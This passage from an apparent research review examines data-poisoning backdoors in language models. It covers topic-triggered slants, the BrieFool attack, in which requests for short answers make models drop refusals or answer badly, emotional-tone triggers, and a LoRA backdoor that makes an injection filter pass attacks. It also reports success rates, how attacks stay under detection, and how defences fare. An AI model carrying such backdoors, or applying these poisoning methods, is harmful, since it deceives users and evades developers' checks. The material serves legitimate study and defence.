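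The filter kept only about 9,200 of the 52,002 examples. The number of poisoned examples that survived varied widely with the topic and the direction of the slant. The next table gives that approximate number, estimated from the published rates, and the drop in quality that GPT-4 found in the poisoned models' answers.

| Attack | Fall in answer quality on the topic | Poisoned examples left, of 520 |
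|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, negative | 2.6 | 3 |
| Joe Biden, negative | 2.0 | 14 |
| OpenAI, positive | 1.0 | 12 |
| Abortion, negative | 1.0 | 64 |
| Abortion, positive | 0.7 | 83 |
| Joe Biden, positive | 0.7 | 106 |

The filter worked where the slant made the answers visibly worse. It also removed nearly all the poisoned code examples. In that attack and the first three in the table, the payload fell to about the rate for a clean model, and in the last three it fell by less. Praise for Biden got through most easily, because a quality filter does not penalize a warm answer about a politician. About a fifth of those poisoned examples survived, compared with 18% of the whole dataset, so the poisoning rate rose slightly.

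The second defence is a debiasing prompt, a sentence that whoever runs the model adds to each query to ask for an accurate and unbiased response. It had almost no effect on the slanted answers, and reduced the planted code less than filtering did. Yan and colleagues conclude that a measure taken at the time of use may not be enough to undo what the model learned in training. Alpaca's general weakness at following side requests must have played a part too. The clean model complied 11% of the time when openly told to be negative about Biden, and there is little reason to expect better compliance with a request to be fair. Yan and colleagues also poisoned GPT-3.5, a stronger model, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The debiasing prompt cut that model's negative answers about Biden from 29% to 12%, still far above the clean model's 0.5%.

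So filtering did better because it removed most of the poisoned examples before the model could learn from them, though it also discarded four-fifths of the training data. It only works if poisoned answers look worse than honest ones, and an attacker can write poisoned answers that don't. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) had one model write short, ordinary answers to Alpaca's questions under a hidden instruction to love some target, such as Catholicism, and deleted every answer that hinted at the target. A filtering model flagged at most 5.8% of the remaining examples, even when it was told the target and exactly how the attack worked. GPT-4.1, trained on the examples that passed the filter, still named Catholicism in 66% of its answers when asked for its favourite in that category, compared with 64% when the researchers instead removed a random tenth of the data.

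That attack is not a version of Virtual Prompt Injection, because all the training examples in its main experiments were poisoned and the preference they instilled was unconditional. It still weakens the idea that a good enough judge, reading one answer at a time, will always find something wrong.

### Larger and newer models

Alpaca 7B was a small model even in 2023, and models have changed a great deal since. Yan and colleagues began to test the effect of size. With full fine-tuning, a 13-billion-parameter Alpaca was about as easy to train to respond negatively as the 7-billion-parameter one, but harder to train to insert the planted line of code. They suggest that larger models are less easily distracted by irrelevant material in their training data.

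With the compute available, still larger models could be trained only with LoRA, which needs less compute because it trains a small set of added weights. As model size increased from 7 to 65 billion parameters, the share of negative answers rose from 33% to 40.5% for Biden and from 16% to 28% for abortion. For OpenAI, it dipped at 13 billion and then climbed to 72.5%. Greater size therefore didn't protect models against slanted answers, though it may have given some protection against the code attack.

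Later results on model size are also mixed. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on book passages mixed with up to 2% hostile answers to questions about Biden. Larger models generally picked up more of the hostility, except in Google's Gemma 2 family, where larger models picked up less. GPT-4 and GPT-4o, poisoned through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, came close to the maximum bias score. The test used 50 other questions about Biden, so it measured how well the models learned the payload but not whether they confined it to that topic.

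In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) tested backdoors that use a type of task as the condition. They added 10 poisoned examples to 1,000 clean ones, so that a model asked to write a poem from a title would include a particular year, animal, place or name. They tried 16 versions of the attack on 12 open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. Under the version that worked best on each model, 11 of the 12 included the planted content more than 70% of the time. The average over all versions was 38.8%. On other tasks, the planted content appeared in about 0.5% of answers. Model size made no consistent difference. However, each task in the collection has its own instruction, so the models may have learned to react to that wording rather than to the task.

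A topic condition can work almost perfectly when the payload is simple. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) poisoned 10% of the training examples to make Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma 3 4B label any tweet about AI as negative. Both models did so for at least 99.67% of new tweets about AI. Another test used a backdoor meant to make models refuse harmless requests about preventing self-harm or reducing the dangers of drug use. With 2% of the examples poisoned, the success rate was between 82% and 100%, although some of those refusals might have occurred without the backdoor.

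The same study found that topic triggers survive paraphrasing better than fixed strings do, which Yan and colleagues had not tested. Developers often have a language model rewrite existing examples to make new training data. When three different models paraphrased poisoned exam questions, every rare-word trigger disappeared, but at least 99.58% of the questions about AI were still about AI. A model trained on the paraphrases gave the attacker's answer to more than 99% of new questions about AI. The attacker's wrong answers also survived the rewriting in these experiments. If the developer instead has another model answer the questions afresh, as the Olmo 3 team did with its chat data, the topic survives but the attacker's answers may not.

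Fewer papers repeat the original experiment directly. *BackdoorLLM* (2024), a benchmark of attacks, lists Virtual Prompt Injection among the attacks it ran on newer models such as Mistral-7B. But it compares success with and without an added backdoor trigger, so it doesn't test a condition that the user's own question meets. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* reused the original data for all three topics on Llama 2 models, with at least 5% of the examples poisoned. It again found that the models learned negative slants, least of all for abortion, but barely learned positive ones. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, planted a negative view of one person in Qwen3.5-4B, a much more recent model, as one of five backdoors for testing detection methods.

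## Conditions on the form of the answer: the BrieFool study

A request for a short answer can accompany a question about anything, so a backdoor triggered by such requests can reach many more users than one triggered by a particular topic. BrieFool, an attack by He and colleagues, is built around generation conditions of this kind. They posted a first version in April 2024 as *TALK TOO MUCH*, which concentrated on length limits, and published a revised one in 2025 at AAAI, a large AI conference. The revision changed most of the experiments, and each version contains measurements that the other lacks.

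### Requests that users already make

Ordinary users never type a trigger word like "cf", so an attacker who relies on one must either get it into their prompts or query the model directly. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) distinguishes attacks in which the user is working with the poisoner from attacks that an honest user sets off by accident. Generation conditions, which specify the form of the answer, suit accidental triggering because users already include them in their requests.

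He et al. give cost as one reason why users ask for short answers. When they wrote, GPT-4 cost $0.06 per thousand output tokens, so a 500-token answer cost 3 cents and a 50-token answer cost 0.3 cents. A length limit can act as a trigger only if the user states it in the prompt, because setting a maximum length in the software adds no words to the prompt.

Length plays a different part in two other attacks. In *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost*, the payload is a longer answer. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the trigger is the length of the input. BrieFool's trigger is a request for a short answer, so even a very long message can meet the condition.

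Users also phrase the same request in many ways, such as "keep it brief" or "no more than twenty words", and a backdoor tied to one phrasing would miss the rest. He and colleagues expect a model to generalize across phrasings because of how it represents text. It turns each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, which acts as a set of coordinates, and texts with similar meanings tend to lie close together. Requests for a short answer should therefore form a tight cluster, away from requests for French or for three paragraphs. If training links the payload to several points in the cluster, the points between them should trigger it too.

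This is a hypothesis. He et al. illustrate it with a drawing of example wordings, but the drawing has no measured axes and they report no distances. Closeness could also reduce precision. "At most 200 words" and "at least 200 words" ask for opposite things, but they may lie near each other because they differ by one word and both concern length.

### What the attacker is trying to achieve

He and colleagues state the attack as two objectives. Let D_b be a set of harmless queries and D_m a set of harmful ones. Let r_b be the proper response to a query and r_m the response that the attacker wants. C_n stands for normal generation conditions and C_s for the target condition. With P for the probability that the model gives a response, the attacker wants both of these to be as low as possible:

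L_n = −(average over q in D_b and D_m of P(r_b | C_n, q))

L_m = −(average over q in D_m of P(r_m | C_s, q))

L_n is low when the model behaves properly under normal conditions, which includes refusing harmful queries. L_m is low when the model responds to harmful queries that come with the target condition the way the attacker wants. In the published version, the attacker can only add examples to the developer's training data, so they have to choose the examples so that the developer's training lowers both L_n and L_m.

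When the payload is compliance with harmful requests, the two objectives cover three of the four possible cases:

| | Normal conditions | Target condition |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless query | Normal answer (L_n) | Not covered |
| Harmful query | Refusal (L_n) | Harmful answer (L_m) |

So this payload appears only when a request is harmful and also meets the condition on the answer's form. Someone who asks for a two-sentence explanation of photosynthesis should get a normal answer, although neither objective requires this.

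The other payload reduces the model's ability, so that it reasons or writes badly only when the condition is present. D_m then consists of ordinary tasks, such as maths problems, and r_m consists of poor answers to them, so the person harmed is the user who asked.

### Choosing wordings that cover the condition

BrieFool prepares its poisoned data in three stages. In the first, He et al. collected varied wordings of the condition. They asked language models for many ways to state it and sorted the results into general requests ("be brief") and specific ones that give a number. They then used BERT, an older Google language model, to turn each wording into an embedding, and picked a subset whose embeddings were as spread out as possible.

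For this they borrowed a method from Sener and Savarese (2017), in *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks*. It addresses the k-center problem: given many points, choose k of them as centers so that no point is far from its nearest center. If d is the distance between two points and S the chosen set, the aim is to minimize the covering radius

max over i of (min over j in S of d(x_i, x_j))

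Finding the best set is computationally hard when there are many points. The greedy method starts with some point and then repeatedly adds the point farthest from those already chosen.

Suppose the embeddings of five invented wordings lie in a plane, and the attacker wants to choose three of the wordings, starting with A. The last three columns give each wording's distance to the nearest chosen wording.

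| Wording | Position | After A | After A and D | After A, D and E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Keep it short" | (0, 0) | chosen | chosen | chosen |
| B: "Be brief" | (1, 0) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| C: "Ten words at most" | (6, 0) | 6.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| D: "Under twelve words" | (6, 1) | 6.1 | chosen | chosen |
| E: "I'm in a hurry" | (0, 4) | 4.0 | 4.0 | chosen |

D is the farthest from A, so the method adds it. C is then close to a chosen wording, so E is the farthest from the set and the method adds it next. The three chosen wordings are a general request, one with a number and one that only implies brevity, and every wording is within a distance of 1 of a chosen one. A random choice of three would include all three kinds only 40% of the time.

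The greedy method doesn't always find the best set, but its covering radius is never more than twice the smallest possible. For example, if three points lie at 0, 1 and 2 on a line and the budget is one point, starting at 0 gives a covering radius of 2, while choosing the middle point gives a radius of 1.

Sener and Savarese used the method to decide which images people should label. They proved a limit, which shrinks with the covering radius, on how far a network's average error on the chosen images can differ from its average error on the whole collection. Labelling one more image does not lower the limit unless it reduces that radius. Their proof concerns image networks and assumes that the network makes no errors on the chosen images, so it does not apply to instruction tuning. It still gives a reason to expect a tenth variant of "be brief" to teach a model little.

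The wordings are limited in variety because, before this selection, He and colleagues had sampled them by keywords, such as "brief" and "short" for general requests and "under" and "less" for specific ones. "I'm in a hurry" contains none of these and might never have entered the pool. A model trained on wordings that share a handful of keywords could learn the keywords instead of the meaning.

### Writing the answers and keeping the best matches

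In the second stage, He and colleagues used another language model, which they call Poison Agent, to write the poisoned answers. They fine-tuned a model such as GPT-3.5-turbo to act as this attacker's assistant. Its answers must carry the payload and satisfy the generation condition, so a poisoned example for a length limit must be short. The examples avoid naming particular people or things, to encourage the target model to learn a general behaviour rather than a specific reply.

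He et al. add that model-written text is more predictable than human text. They argue that training on it makes the attacker's outputs more likely with little effect on other behaviour, but they do not compare it with human-written poisoned data.

The first version also mixed in a smaller number of harmful queries without a length limit, each followed by a refusal. Like the matched refusals in Souly and colleagues' experiments, these show the model that it should still refuse when the condition is absent. The published version does not mention them. Its clean data came from a human feedback dataset released by Anthropic, which may have supplied some refusals anyway.

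The third stage keeps the pairs of instruction and answer that fit together best. For an instruction I and an answer of L tokens t₁ to t_L, the zero-shot score is the average log-probability that a model assigns to the answer's tokens:

s_zero = (1/L) × sum over j of log p(t_j | I, t₁, …, t_{j−1})

If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25, the score is −0.92. The one-shot score is the same average with a reference pair e placed in front of the instruction as an example. If the example raises the probabilities to 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5, the score rises to −0.54. The match score of e is the share of pairs whose score it raises:

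MS(e) = (number of pairs with s_one > s_zero) / (number of pairs)

An example that helps with four pairs out of five therefore has a match score of 0.8. Llama 2 7B did all the scoring, so the attacker needs no access to the model under attack.

Li, Hui and colleagues (2023) introduced the scores in *One-Shot Learning as Instruction Data Prospector for Large Language Models* to find the most useful examples in an ordinary dataset. They reasoned that an example that helps a model when it appears in the prompt will also help as training data. A 7-billion-parameter Llama fine-tuned on the 7,525 Alpaca examples that scored above 0.8 beat text-davinci-003 in 32.5% of comparisons, compared with 25.4% for the same model trained on all 52,002 examples.

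That method places each candidate example in the prompt in turn and scores it separately. He et al. describe e as a standard, high-quality reference, but then rank the poisoned pairs by match score. Their account makes sense only if each poisoned pair is used as e in turn.

The BrieFool study reports no experiment that leaves out a stage, so we can't tell how much the spread-out wordings or the match scores contribute. Yan and colleagues planted working topic backdoors using varied queries and no matching step.

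### How success rises with the poisoning rate

For the refusal payload, He and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 2,000 examples from Anthropic's data mixed with poisoned ones. The condition was a length limit, worded in various ways. GPT-4 scored each answer's harmfulness from 1 to 5, based on how seriously the answer broke a usage policy. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that the model accepted. The example counts in the table are approximate, calculated from the rates.

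| Poisoning rate | Poisoned examples | GPT-3.5-turbo | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 10 | 15.4% | 8.2% | 26.0% |
| 1% | 20 | 57.5% | 38.1% | 59.8% |
| 3% | 60 | 85.3% | 75.3% | 91.8% |
| 5% | 100 | 92.9% | 84.2% | 94.0% |
| 10% | 200 | 94.3% | 91.5% | 95.8% |

Most of the rise occurs between 10 and 60 examples. GPT-3.5-turbo's average harmfulness score also rose, from 2.16 at the lowest poisoning rate to 4.51 at the highest, so the model was giving seriously harmful answers, not just failing to refuse.

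A request for brevity might weaken refusals by itself, so these rates should be compared with those of unpoisoned models. The published version doesn't give this comparison for this payload, but the first version does. The payload appeared in 1.0% of answers from unpoisoned GPT-3.5-turbo and 2.5% of those from unpoisoned Mistral-7B under length limits, averaged over four subject areas. Brevity alone therefore explains almost none of the effect.

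As with Yan and colleagues' topic attacks, these results don't show whether success depends on the number of poisoned examples or their share of the training data. With 20 poisoned examples, the first version reported an average success rate of 94.8% on GPT-3.5-turbo, compared with 57.5% for about the same number here. The two figures are not directly comparable because the first version assumed that the attacker ran the fine-tuning, used different test questions, and counted an answer as a success if it scored above 6 on a ten-point scale.

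To measure false activation, He and colleagues sent harmful requests without the target condition. With 5% of the data poisoned, all three models accepted fewer than 4% of these requests, and the average harmfulness score stayed below 1.72. At 7%, the highest average score was 1.80. They plot results up to 10% but discuss none beyond 7%. The widely quoted 94.3% comes from the model trained with 10% poisoned data, so the "below 4%" result should be compared with the 92.9% at 5% poisoning instead.

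The attack also has a cost in general ability, which He and colleagues measured on GPT-3.5-turbo with MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of knowledge.

| Payload | Initial model | 1% poisoned | 5% poisoned | 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped refusals | 72.6 | 72.3 | 71.5 | 69.1 |
| Degraded ability | 72.6 | 72.0 | 70.6 | 67.2 |

A developer who compared scores before and after fine-tuning could easily attribute a loss of one or two points at 5% to the fine-tuning itself, but might well investigate a loss of 3.5 or 5.4 points. An attacker therefore has good reason to stop at 5%, where GPT-3.5-turbo's success rate is only 1.4 points lower than at 10%. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, hardly changed.

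### Other conditions and the loss of ability

He and colleagues repeated the refusal attack at 5% poisoning with each of their five conditions. They report that the average harmfulness score exceeded 4 in most cases, but show the results only in a chart.

Some of these conditions are better evidence than others that a model can learn a meaning. People can ask for a short answer without using any particular word, but requests that meet the other four conditions nearly always contain a specific word ("French", "active" for the active voice, "sentence" or "paragraph"). For those four, a model that had learned one word would do about as well as a model that had learned the condition, much as with the verb tense in Schram's experiments.

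For the loss-of-ability payload, the researchers tested reasoning on school-level maths problems and writing on tasks from MT-Bench, a set of questions that GPT-4 grades. They again report the results in charts, without exact numbers. With 5% of the data poisoned, reasoning stayed close to the clean model's level without the condition and dropped sharply with it. Writing dropped less with the condition, but was slightly worse than the clean model's even without it.

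Models solve maths problems better when they write out their steps, so a clean model would probably also lose accuracy if asked to be brief. The charts label one set of bars "clean" and the other "poisoned (activated)", but He and colleagues do not state whether the clean model was also given the length limit. If it was not, some of the drop in maths accuracy may come from the limit rather than the backdoor.

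A related experiment in the first version of the paper does include unpoisoned models under length limits as a control. The backdoor in this experiment made models answer simple factual questions wrongly whenever the user asked for brevity. Under length limits, GPT-3.5-turbo was wrong 3.5% of the time without poisoning and 95.5% of the time after training on 20 poisoned examples. Mistral-7B's error rate rose from 2.5% to 98.5%. In one case, the poisoned GPT-3.5-turbo solved a subtraction problem about sweets correctly when it was free to explain itself, but gave the wrong number when it had to be brief. A backdoor can therefore make short answers wrong, at least on easy questions that need little reasoning.

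### Three defences

He and colleagues tested their attack against three well-known defences, along with a "random filtering" that they do not describe.

ONION looks for words that don't belong. It deletes each word of the input in turn and measures how the perplexity changes according to a language model, in this case Llama 2 7B. For a word w in an input x, the measure of suspicion is

perplexity(x) − perplexity(x without w)

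ONION removes "cf" from "The plot was cf gripping" because the sentence is far more predictable without it. It removes nothing from "Explain photosynthesis in two sentences" because no single-word deletion makes that text more predictable.

In back-translation, the defender translates the whole query into Chinese and back into English before passing it to the model. This is likely to remove a rare word, but a request for a short answer keeps its meaning, though the wording may change.

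In re-alignment, the defender fine-tunes the poisoned model again on a few harmful requests paired with refusals, usually with some ordinary examples to preserve its other abilities. In *Stealthy and Persistent Unalignment on Large Language Models via Backdoor Injections*, Cao, Cao and Chen (2023) first fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo, without a trigger, to answer every harmful question in their main test. After one pass of training on 20 refusals, the model answered none of those questions.

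The next table gives the attack success rate after each defence. He and colleagues also report how far each rate dropped, from which we can tell that the target was GPT-3.5-turbo with 10% of the data poisoned. The comparison attacks are a standard backdoor from DecodingTrust, a project that tests the trustworthiness of GPT models, and two versions of an attack by Cao and colleagues that adds a short or a long fixed text to a harmful request.

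| Attack | No defence | Random filtering | Back-translation | ONION | Re-alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DecodingTrust | 34.8% | 27.9% | 2.8% | 4.1% | 1.9% |
| Cao and colleagues, short trigger | 53.3% | 49.5% | 12.4% | 5.7% | 5.1% |
| Cao and colleagues, long trigger | 53.3% | 52.7% | 25.1% | 40.8% | 18.3% |
| BrieFool | 94.3% | 93.5% | 88.0% | 93.1% | 76.8% |

Because of how ONION works, it would fail in the same way against any trigger that is a normal part of a sentence. The 88.0% after back-translation is more informative. Back-translation is the closest thing in the study to a rewording test, and the payload survived when a machine rephrased the request. The test is mild, however, since a translation of "keep it short" is likely to come back with "short" or "brief" in it.

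The re-alignment result is harder to interpret. The defence used only 10 harmful requests with refusals and 10 ordinary examples, repeated eight times, and a developer could easily use a hundred times as much data. But the same 20 examples almost eliminated the effect of the short fixed trigger, so the defence was not too weak to have any effect.

Cao and colleagues suggest why some backdoors survive re-alignment, which trains the model to refuse harmful requests without the trigger. This training also affects requests with the trigger if the model processes both kinds of request similarly. The researchers compared the activity inside a poisoned Llama 2 model on harmful requests with and without the trigger, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two patterns point in the same direction. In the middle layers, the similarity was between 0.82 and 0.95 for triggers of a few words, and between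 0.43 and 0.72 for triggers longer than the request itself.

The long triggers survived re-alignment better than the short ones, as this account predicts. After the strongest re-alignment of GPT-3.5-turbo, short triggers still worked on 2.3% to 6.7% of harmful requests, and long triggers on 70% to 72%.

A length limit is usually only a few words, so on this account BrieFool should have been fragile. It may have lasted because it was more firmly established at the start, with about 200 poisoned examples compared with the 20 that Cao and colleagues used. Or a familiar request such as "be brief" may change the model's internal activity more than a few random words do. Nobody has measured this for BrieFool.

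A more direct approach would be to add length limits to the harmful requests used for re-alignment and pair these with refusals too. Cao et al. point out that the trigger is protected because the defender does not know it. But common generation conditions are much easier to guess than an arbitrary string. He et al. did not report testing this approach.

### The comparison with fixed triggers

BrieFool did better than the two older attacks at every poisoning rate, and neither of them scored above 57.2% on any model. The comparison is unfair to the older attacks because they are built to respond to one fixed string, and He and colleagues state that they ran all experiments with varied instructions instead of a single trigger phrase.

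Cao and colleagues reported success rates between 83% and 96% on GPT-3.5-turbo with their own triggers, and triggered examples made up only about 3% to 5% of their training data. He and colleagues' version of the attack had a success rate of 39.6% at 3% poisoning and 45.3% at 5%. The gap between BrieFool and fixed triggers therefore shows that training on varied wordings helps a backdoor respond to varied wordings, but not that a generation condition is easier to plant or stronger once planted.

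It's also unclear what the test inputs for the older attacks contained. If they had only ordinary length requests and no fixed trigger, ONION should have found no odd words to delete. But it cut the short-trigger attack from 53.3% to 5.7%, which suggests that the inputs did contain odd words. In that case the low starting rate needs another explanation, which He and colleagues do not give.

### Where the condition ends

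The abstract of the published version describes a model that behaves normally under "normal/other generation conditions", but He and colleagues tested only the normal ones. They measured false activation by leaving out the target condition, and they report no results for harmful requests with a different condition, such as a request for a long answer.

This leaves several possibilities for what the models learned. In a model poisoned with length limits, the backdoor might respond only to requests for a short answer, as intended. It might instead respond to any mention of length, such as "write at least 500 words", or to any instruction about the form of the answer, such as a request for French. In all three cases, the model would accept harmful requests that include an instruction to be brief and refuse those with no instruction about form, which would produce the published results.

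The test wordings raise a similar doubt. The first version of the paper varied its tests with 50 general and 50 specific length requests, and the published version also tested different instructions. Neither version reports that these wordings were absent from training, or that any of them lacked the keywords used to collect the training wordings.

*MetaBackdoor* checked for such shortcuts. A model trained to respond to long inputs might instead be responding to odd wording, padding or the length of the chat template, so the paper changed features of a backdoored model's input separately. Among other things, this ruled out the raw length of the sequence as the cause. A simpler first check for BrieFool would be to send the same harmful requests to the same poisoned models and ask for a long answer.

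## Does the model learn the meaning or the words?

He and colleagues' results fit a model that has learned what it means to ask for a short answer, but they also fit one that has learned a handful of words such as "brief". Their reasoning about embeddings is a version of a more general argument that a model will learn the meaning:

1. Language models represent meanings, such as a text's topic or tone, in a way that stays much the same when the wording changes.
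2. Training on poisoned examples can tie a payload to such a representation.
3. The backdoor will therefore activate on wordings that were never in the training data.

A word that all the poisoned examples share fits the data as well as their meaning does. The argument that the model learns the meaning therefore works only if training favours the meaning over the word.

### Do models represent tone?

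Liu and colleagues began their work on emotional triggers by testing the first premise. They rewrote neutral instructions in an emotional tone, then rewrote the results to remove the emotion. All three versions asked for the same thing. When they plotted the internal activity of a clean Llama 2 model as it processed them, the emotional versions formed separate clusters, while the de-emotionalized versions fell back among the neutral ones. This happened with all four tones they tried (hostile, cold, excited and humble).

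The de-emotionalized texts are a useful control because they are rewrites too, so rewriting alone can't explain the separation. But emotional texts also contain more capitals, exclamation marks and swear words, which could separate the clusters even if the model didn't represent anything as abstract as tone. The plots use t-SNE, which reduces thousands of dimensions to two. It keeps near neighbours together, but the distances it shows between clusters are unreliable.

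Liu and colleagues also describe the clusters inconsistently. They say emotional texts are well separated from neutral ones when they introduce the attack, but they say the same kind of text overlaps heavily with clean text when they explain why a clustering-based defence failed. Both descriptions could be right if they refer to different internal representations, but Liu and colleagues do not reconcile them.

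The first premise is still the easiest to accept. Chat models usually respond appropriately to both angry and calm messages, which they could hardly do if they could not tell the two apart.

### Can training tie a payload to a representation?

Some support for the second premise comes from outside backdoor research. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) examines how fine-tuning on harmless data can lead to misaligned behaviour in another domain. For each layer l of the network, the researchers measured how far fine-tuning had moved the model's representation of the training queries:

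s_l = average over training queries of (ĥ_l − h_l)

Here h_l is the model's activity at the last token of a query before fine-tuning, and ĥ_l is the activity after it. The researchers then added λs_l to the original model's activity at every token of some new queries, where λ sets the strength. This produced significantly more misaligned answers than adding a random vector did.

Shifting a model's representation of a query can therefore change its behaviour even when the query's words stay the same. However, s_l averages all the changes that fine-tuning made to the representations of the training queries, so it may not correspond to a topic or a tone.

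*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) gives a reason for doubt. It studies Gaperon-8B, a model with a harmless backdoor, planted during pretraining, that makes it switch from English to French after a nine-token Latin phrase. The study used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a property from a model's internal activity. In the middle and late layers, the probes still classified the triggered text as English, which suggests that the phrase had not activated the model's ordinary representation of French. Attention in the early layers had combined the trigger's tokens into a signal that then travelled separately from the model's representation of language.

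So training can build a new path for a backdoor even when the model already has a relevant representation. But the trigger was a fixed string unrelated in meaning to French, so the experiment cannot show what happens when the trigger is itself a meaning.

### A backdoor triggered by tone

To test the third step, Liu and colleagues rewrote 364 of about 36,400 Alpaca instructions (a poisoning rate of 1%) in an emotional tone and paired them with a fixed sentence as the payload. They trained four models of about 7 billion parameters on the mixture and tested them on 2,000 new emotional instructions. The payload appeared in 99.3% to 99.75% of the answers. Three other models, including Llama 3 and Qwen3, gave similar results.

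The attack also made classifiers of news stories and questions give wrong labels, with a success rate of at least 98.25%. For news stories, a poisoning rate of 0.5% was enough to achieve a success rate of 99.9% or more. Accuracy on clean text usually changed little, but Mistral's accuracy on news stories was 90.2%, compared with 95.3% after clean fine-tuning.

These texts were new, but they may have shared many words and patterns with the poisoned ones. Liu and colleagues therefore changed some surface features of 500 test instructions. The table gives the success rate averaged over the four main models.

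| Test instruction | Payload appeared |
|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.0% |
| Neutral, with capitals added | 3.4% |
| Neutral, with repeated punctuation added | 5.8% |
| Neutral, with emoji added | 31.0% |
| Neutral, with all three added | 45.3% |
| Emotional | 98.4% |
| Emotional, without emphatic capitals | 96.2% |
| Emotional, without repeated punctuation | 97.6% |
| Emotional, without emoji | 96.3% |
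| Emotional, without any of the three | 93.1% |

The backdoor doesn't require these three features, since it still succeeds 93.1% of the time when all of them are removed. But the features alone can sometimes trigger it, contrary to the paper's conclusion. Adding all three to neutral instructions produced the payload nearly half the time on average, and 65.6% of the time in Qwen2.5.

### Are capitals, swearing and urgency tone or words?

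Whether that 45.3% counts as false activation depends on the definition of tone. A calm request followed by an angry face and a row of exclamation marks is arguably no longer calm. Writers can convey tone only through words, punctuation and layout, so a model that reacts to these features is not necessarily taking a shortcut.

Messages whose tone doesn't match the usual signs of hostility can show whether a model has learned the meaning or the words. "That was a damn good soup, can I have the recipe?" contains a swear word but isn't angry. "I have now asked for this three times" is angry, though it has no swearing, capitals or demand for speed. A model that has learned to detect hostility itself should produce the payload only for the second message.

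Liu and colleagues compared emotional texts with de-emotionalized ones, using 200 instructions for each tone. The payload appeared for 93% to 99% of the emotional versions and none of the de-emotionalized ones. They take this as proof of a causal link between emotional style and the backdoor. But removing the emotion also removed the swearing and urgent wording, and they never removed either one without removing the emotion. The result shows only that the backdoor needs something that was removed.

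The cold tone is better evidence that the model learned meaning, because its success rate was 93% even though detached messages rarely contain swearing or capitals. But cold and humble messages have stock phrases of their own, which the model could have learned instead. The researchers don't state whether these figures come from one poisoned model or four. If a single model trained on hostile messages also responded to humble ones, it had learned to detect emotion in general. If each tone had its own model, the results don't show that a model trained on one tone ignores the others.

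Style does not always make a good trigger. *AdvBDGen* tested prompts rewritten in an informal style as triggers while training a model to prefer one answer over another. These rewrites did not reliably produce a backdoor, even with up to 5% of the data poisoned. The payload was harder to learn than a fixed sentence, because the model had to give a harmful answer that suited each prompt. Informal text is probably also closer to neutral text than hostile text is.

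The same researchers then trained a language model to write better triggers, and the result shows how readily training produces fixed strings. They rewarded the model for rewriting prompts so that the meaning stayed the same but a second model could recognize the rewrites. It learned to insert the same string every time. It produced varied paraphrases only when they also rewarded it for evading a third, weaker model, which could easily spot a fixed string.

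These paraphrases worked as triggers, and some new wordings also activated the backdoor. The researchers sampled 100 new rewrites for each of 512 test prompts, and on average 40% to 60% of them activated the backdoor. With the informal style, only 10% to 20% did.

### What the defences did

Liu and colleagues tested five defences. The next table gives the results for four of them on Llama 2 with Alpaca. For comparison, it includes the Composite Backdoor Attack, which requires two particular words in different parts of the prompt.

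| Defence | Success rate, emotional trigger | Success rate, two-word trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.55% | 89.95% |
| ONION, which deletes words that look out of place | 99.45% | 11.67% |
| SANDE, which retrains the model to remove the backdoor | 99.45% | 89.45% |
| Four more rounds of training on clean data | 94.10% | 74.25% |
| CleanGen, which compares the output with a clean model's | 0% | 0% |

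The fifth defence, CUBE, clusters the training examples to find the poisoned ones. On the question dataset, it flagged none of the emotional examples and 16% of those with the two-word trigger.

Surviving a defence is weak evidence that a trigger is semantic, because fixed phrases can survive too. ONION also failed against a fixed phrase at the start of the prompt, which still triggered the backdoor every time on the news stories with Llama 2. SANDE made almost no difference to either attack in the table. CUBE missed every example with a fixed opening phrase and every emotional one.

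The triggers differ more after clean training. On Alpaca, the success rates of two fixed opening phrases fell from about 99% to 61% and 81%, while the emotional trigger still worked 94% of the time. On the news stories, however, one of these phrases still worked every time after clean training. The emotional trigger may have persisted on Alpaca because the model had learned it firmly, rather than because it had learned a meaning.

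CleanGen succeeded because it does not rely on the trigger. At each step, it compares the probabilities that the suspect model and a trusted model give to the next token, and replaces the token if the suspect model's probability is much higher. This makes a fixed sentence easy to catch, but a slight slant spread over a whole answer would probably be harder. The defender also needs a trusted model for the same task, and someone who has one may have little use for the suspect model.

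### A trigger reduced to one token

The clearest evidence that models tend to learn the words rather than the meaning comes from *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026). An adapter is a file of the weights that LoRA adds to a model and trains, and many people download adapters made by strangers. Lelle trained adapters that turned Qwen 2.5 1.5B into a filter for prompt injections, with a backdoor that made it label an attack as harmless if a certain citation came before it. The citation began with "per" and named a specific numbered section of an RFC, one of the documents that define internet standards.

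Lelle expected the backdoor to generalize by structure, so that a numbered section of any technical standard would activate it. A general pattern seemed more compact than an exact string, and an adapter can store little. To check, Lelle placed 42 prefixes from ten categories in front of the attacks in the test set. The table gives the average success rate for each category.

| Prefix | 20 poisoned examples | 25 | 50 |
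|---|---|---|---|
| The citation used in training | 53% | 100% | 100% |
| The same citation with altered case, spacing or punctuation | 43% | 98% | 100% |
| Other RFC citations, with a section | 26% | 92% | 96% |
| RFC citations without a section | 20% | 81% | 90% |
| Other technical standards, with a section | 4% | 20% | 17% |
| Other technical standards, without a section | 3% | 16% | 18% |
| A section number alone | 0% | 3% | 5% |
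| Legal citations | 1% | 3% | 5% |
| Rare phrases | 1% | 3% | 3% |
| Claims of authority | 0% | 1% | 1% |

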